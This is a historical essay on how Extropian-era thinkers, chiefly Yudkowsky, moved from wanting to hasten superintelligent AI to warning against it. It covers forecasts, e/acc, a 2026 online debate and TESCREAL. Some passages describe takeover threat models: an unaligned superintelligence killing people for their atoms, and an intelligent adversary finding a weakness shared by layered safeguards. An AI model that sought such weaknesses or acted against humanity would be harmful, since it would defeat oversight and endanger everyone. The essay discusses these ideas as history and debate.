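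The attention lasted through the year. More turned his reply into a press release for various media (More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*). Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, presented the choice as "Star Trek or Terminator?" in a piece that a local American newspaper ran in October. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, reported that the magazine Brill's Content had put Joy on its November list of influential people because of the essay, then explained why he found the essay badly disappointing. These reports don't show that any laboratory gave up a line of research. The subscriber who had counted the letters instead predicted a political effect, that every group that wanted to coerce others would learn to speak of "relinquishment".

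## Since 2000: What became of the camps

In the summer of 2000, while *Wired* was printing readers' responses to Bill Joy, Eliezer Yudkowsky was starting an institute to build a superhuman AI as soon as it could afford to. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then Yudkowsky, once the chief advocate of acceleration, had become the best-known member of the doomsday camp. Several of the people he had argued with on the Extropians' list had hardly changed their views.

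### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of autobiographical essays, collected on the website Read the Sequences. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he identified the belief that had misled him, that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. When people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial.

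By 1997 he was also arguing that people can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, because if it is, nothing they do matters. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed, with some pain, how he had used this argument against anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity. He would answer that either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine wasn't wrong.

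Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Damien Sullivan had told him this in 1996 with the words "I care." Such a preference carried no moral weight on Yudkowsky's premises, but people who had it would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected it, and he could not bear the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. So he started to design a fallback morality for a machine that failed to derive one from pure logic.

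Yudkowsky considered this a small repair. But to make it, he had to think for the first time about how a programmer would give a machine a morality, and this led him to abandon the old argument. He decided that he had treated "should" as a force that binds any mind that understands it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that by "right" people mean whatever an argument could move every possible mind to do. A machine could understand a moral argument perfectly and have no motive to act on it, as Nick Bostrom had warned him in December 1998.

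In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected a Power to question its goals until it found the true ones, and had warned programmers against building in rules. He eventually came to think that a mind able to rewrite itself would tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the future. On his website he explained why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. By 2016 Yudkowsky was challenging the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of several statements about dangerous AI Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with one of them, that AIs are "not automatically nice".

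### Safety, but still in a hurry

Yudkowsky's plans changed more slowly than his philosophy. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he called AI an existential risk, Bostrom's term for something that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cripple its future. He noted that badly programmed superintelligence came fourth among the eleven sudden disasters on Bostrom's list, but he still argued against slowing AI development.

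His best reason was that as computers improve, researchers need less genius to build an AI but just as much understanding to make it friendly. After a long enough delay, any good programmer might be able to build an AI, perhaps by accident. He concluded that it would be best to create a friendly AI soon after AI became possible.

That is a strong case for starting work on safety early. It supports building the machine early only if the safety work is ready in time, and Yudkowsky assumed it would be. He expected a project to spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on its friendliness. He also opposed regulation, because he thought a committee would enforce whichever guidelines it found most plausible. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers having the most advanced projects.

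In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky later thought he should have stopped at this point and reconsidered everything. Because he had presented friendliness as a contingency plan, he could gradually raise the probability that he had been wrong and repair his case for speed after each concession.

Yudkowsky dated the real break to late 2002, when he asked himself what his 1997 designs would have done if anybody had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had been reasoning as if he were graded on a curve and only needed the best project available. Having the best project doesn't help if every available project would kill everybody. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready". He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, including *Creating Friendly AI* and the essay that made his name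 on the list.

His new rule was not to step on any ground until he knew it was safe. The rule alone doesn't justify waiting, because in 1999 he had argued that standing still was dangerous too. It makes sense if, as he had come to believe, a careless attempt is almost certain to be fatal and waiting is not.

In a comment on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who went on to co-found DeepMind, doubted the new strategy. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and probably have no effect on the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in being faster if the plan doesn't lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky, who had himself stressed the time pressure nine years earlier, said that he had to put it and his rivals out of his mind to see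 the problem clearly.

Legg was right that other people would not wait. But Yudkowsky had not yet concluded that nobody should build the machine. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting with his institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it".

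### Three schools in place of the camps

In 1996 Yudkowsky had divided opinion by what people felt about the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) divided it by what they thought would cause it, and gave each of three schools a core claim and a stronger one:

- **Accelerating Change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves that let people predict the dates of inventions. He named Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
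- **Event Horizon.** Minds greater than human will make the future different in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, the future is absolutely unpredictable, just as nobody can say where a chess computer will move without playing as well as it does. This was Vernor Vinge's school.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** Smarter minds can make still smarter ones. In the strong version, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits. He listed I. J. Good and himself.

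The process keeps growing only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one other. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, each round produces more improvements than the last. Robin Hanson objected long ago that people make the easiest improvements first, which is a reason to expect the average to fall below one.

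Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims of the three views support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes that they continue smoothly past the point where, according to the other two views, prediction fails or progress suddenly speeds up.

The schools are closer to the three meanings of "Singularity" that Hal Finney distinguished in 1996 than to the camps. None of the schools implies that the event will be good or bad. Yudkowsky stayed in the intelligence explosion school even as he went from wanting to hurry the explosion to fearing it. The names also caused some confusion. The libertarian magazine Reason (2007) called Kurzweil's school "Accelerationist" because its members expected change to speed up, whether or not they wanted to hasten it.

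### Vinge and Hanson

In a talk in September 2005, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". He was comparing it only with other futures that contain no catastrophe, and did not say that such futures were likely. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees on how dangerous the present century might be, and added that the Singularity could itself be catastrophic.

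Vinge still thought, as he had in 1998, that a slow transition would be much safer than a hard takeoff. He now wrote that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and arrive without warning, like an earthquake, while a soft takeoff would take years and people might disagree about when it began.

He still recommended intelligence amplification, because it might let researchers keep up with events. Since nobody could ban secret military work on it, he wanted much more public work, with as many people as possible benefiting. He still took seriously the danger from people's evolutionary past, though, a point he now credited to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis joked that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Den Otter had seriously held much the same position in 1999.

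Hanson kept studying the consequences of uploading. *The Age of Em* (2016) expands his 1994 essay into a book-length description of an economy run by copied minds on very low wages. He also continued the 1998 argument about speed in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated at length whether a single machine could quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

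### How the dates turned out

By October 2026 most of the dates that these writers gave had passed:

| Forecast | Date given | Record to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | within 30 years; a surprise before 2005 or after 2030 | not by 2023; the wider range is still open |
| Yudkowsky (1996): the end of history | 2025 | did not happen |
| Yudkowsky (1999): nanotechnology war | 2003, or before 2015 | did not happen |
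| Yudkowsky (1999): seed AI | 2006 or 2020 | not by 2020; AI now helps people write the code for new AI |
| Yudkowsky (1999): a human becomes a Power | 2025 or 2040 | not by 2025; the later date is still open |
| Singularity Institute: AI passes the human level | 2005 to 2020 | not by 2020 |

In 1995, seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, also estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. Neither had happened by late 2026, so any earlier date they gave was too early.

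The seed AI forecast is the hardest to judge. Yudkowsky imagined a program built to improve its own design, and nobody had one in 2020. Programmers at AI companies now use AI to write much of their code, including code for new models, but Yudkowsky did not have in mind an assistant that people supervise. Still, his later date may prove wrong by years rather than generations.

Yudkowsky's worst mistake was about the order of events. In 1999 he argued for hurrying to build an AI because he expected nanotechnology to bring a war before anybody could build one. Instead, AI advanced, and nobody has built Drexler's assemblers. If Yudkowsky had built his AI by 2010, he would have created a danger he now considers fatal to avoid a war that never came. Hanson's suggestion that uploads might come before AI also looks wrong so far, since nobody has uploaded a person.

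Vinge's range has held up best, but it was 25 years wide, and he died in 2024, before he could see whether it was right. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. When forecasts are spread over many decades, at least one will be close even if the reasoning behind it was poor. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* was on the list in the late 1990s and used to find its timelines unrealistically optimistic. Recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful, though the missed dates were still wrong.

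### Hurry and caution in the 2020s

New advocates took up acceleration after Yudkowsky abandoned it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online slogan in 2022, and its supporters want companies to develop AI quickly and with little regulation. It draws partly on the British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing developed separately from the Extropians' list. At the University of Warwick in the 1990s, he described capitalism and computing as a single self-accelerating process that people cannot control, and he did not promise that it would turn out well for them.

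In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan summarises the investor Marc Andreessen's view that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Max More had argued similarly against Joy in 2000, saying that people would die while the research was delayed.

Andreessen's case for speed differs from Yudkowsky's of 1996 because Andreessen expects AI to give people food and medicine, which they already want. His argument doesn't require an objective meaning of life for machines to discover, but it does depend on the machines continuing to serve people once they are more capable than their owners. Yudkowsky had assumed that the Powers would take care of that themselves.

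Some of the people who call for caution about AI are also building it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned about the dangers of AI and called for rules requiring developers to disclose how they test for them. Several researchers have also resigned from AI companies and warned that their employers were neglecting safety.

Amodei fits none of the camps of the 1990s. He wants to build advanced AI while taking precautions, which is roughly what Bostrom asked of Yudkowsky in 1998. He also faces the problem Vinge raised in 1993, because a company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage. An agreement to slow down would solve this only if everyone kept to it.

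### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the discussion as an Extropian revival, with the same people arguing about the same issues. Its writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp" and watched an edited recording, so his account may not be entirely fair to Yudkowsky.

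Max More argued, much as he had against Joy, that not using AI is also a risk. Yudkowsky held that anyone who builds a superintelligence by present methods will kill everybody. He argued that nobody can see how today's language models reach their answers, so nobody can check what goals a more powerful one would have. It would kill people even without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. He now considered Friendly AI a failed project.

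The writer for Mindplex was unmoved, because people are also black boxes to one another. That is true, but people have had thousands of years to learn what others tend to want, and no single person has the power to kill everyone. Neither safeguard would apply to an unfamiliar mind with superhuman abilities.

The other speakers preferred a "Swiss cheese" approach, layering several imperfect safeguards so that each covers holes in the others. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons, and an intelligent opponent would look for a weakness they share. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten and their failures are independent, only one act in 10,000 gets past them all. But if one act in a hundred exploits a weakness that all four share, the failure rate is at least a hundred times higher.

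Yudkowsky wanted a global treaty, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. His proposal addresses what would happen to anyone who broke a ban, which Vinge left open in 1993, but it requires the two governments to agree on the danger and find the data centres.

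The uploading camp's hope survived in a milder form. Some argued that if nobody can align a powerful AI, people might be safer enhancing their own brains or merging with the machines. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." That was also true of the people on the list, but it is a weak argument for living with unaligned machines, because none of the four could overpower the others.

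### What the present owes the Extropians

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru think the old movement explains much about Silicon Valley. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven beliefs and movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Torres considers the bundle a secular religion, and a dangerous one, because believers might sacrifice living people for a distant paradise.

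Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Their quarrel is hard to follow without knowing this. Brennan compares these assumptions to the belief in elections and free speech that Republicans and Democrats share. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

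The history of the mailing list supports Brennan on this point. Its members shared most of those assumptions, but some concluded that people should hurry, others that they should take precautions or escape to Mars. The assumptions still don't determine which policy people support. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on the most urgent practical question than Andreessen is.

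The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied how transhumanist thought shifted from hopes of boundless expansion to concern about threats to human existence. That description fits Yudkowsky's career well but More's poorly. More was still writing about the Singularity in 2025, publishing the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

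People who admire the Extropians also disagree about how much they achieved. On the newsletter Roots of Progress, somebody suggested that the community had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. One of the Extropy Institute's two founders replied that its members had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural networks. The claim about Bitcoin is plausible but unproven. Bitcoin's creator is still anonymous, but three of the people most often suspected, Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, belonged to the Extropians' circle. The claim about neural networks is much too generous, because researchers were already building them in the 1950s.

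The Extropians' influence is easier to trace in the debate about AI safety. In 1998, long before anyone had built a machine to which the question applied, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on their mailing list about whether a superintelligence would need its builders to give it good values. Good and Vinge had published their ideas elsewhere, so others could have reached the same question without the Extropians. But Yudkowsky's institute, which grew directly out of his years on the list, was working on it when Legg and other AI builders joined the debate.
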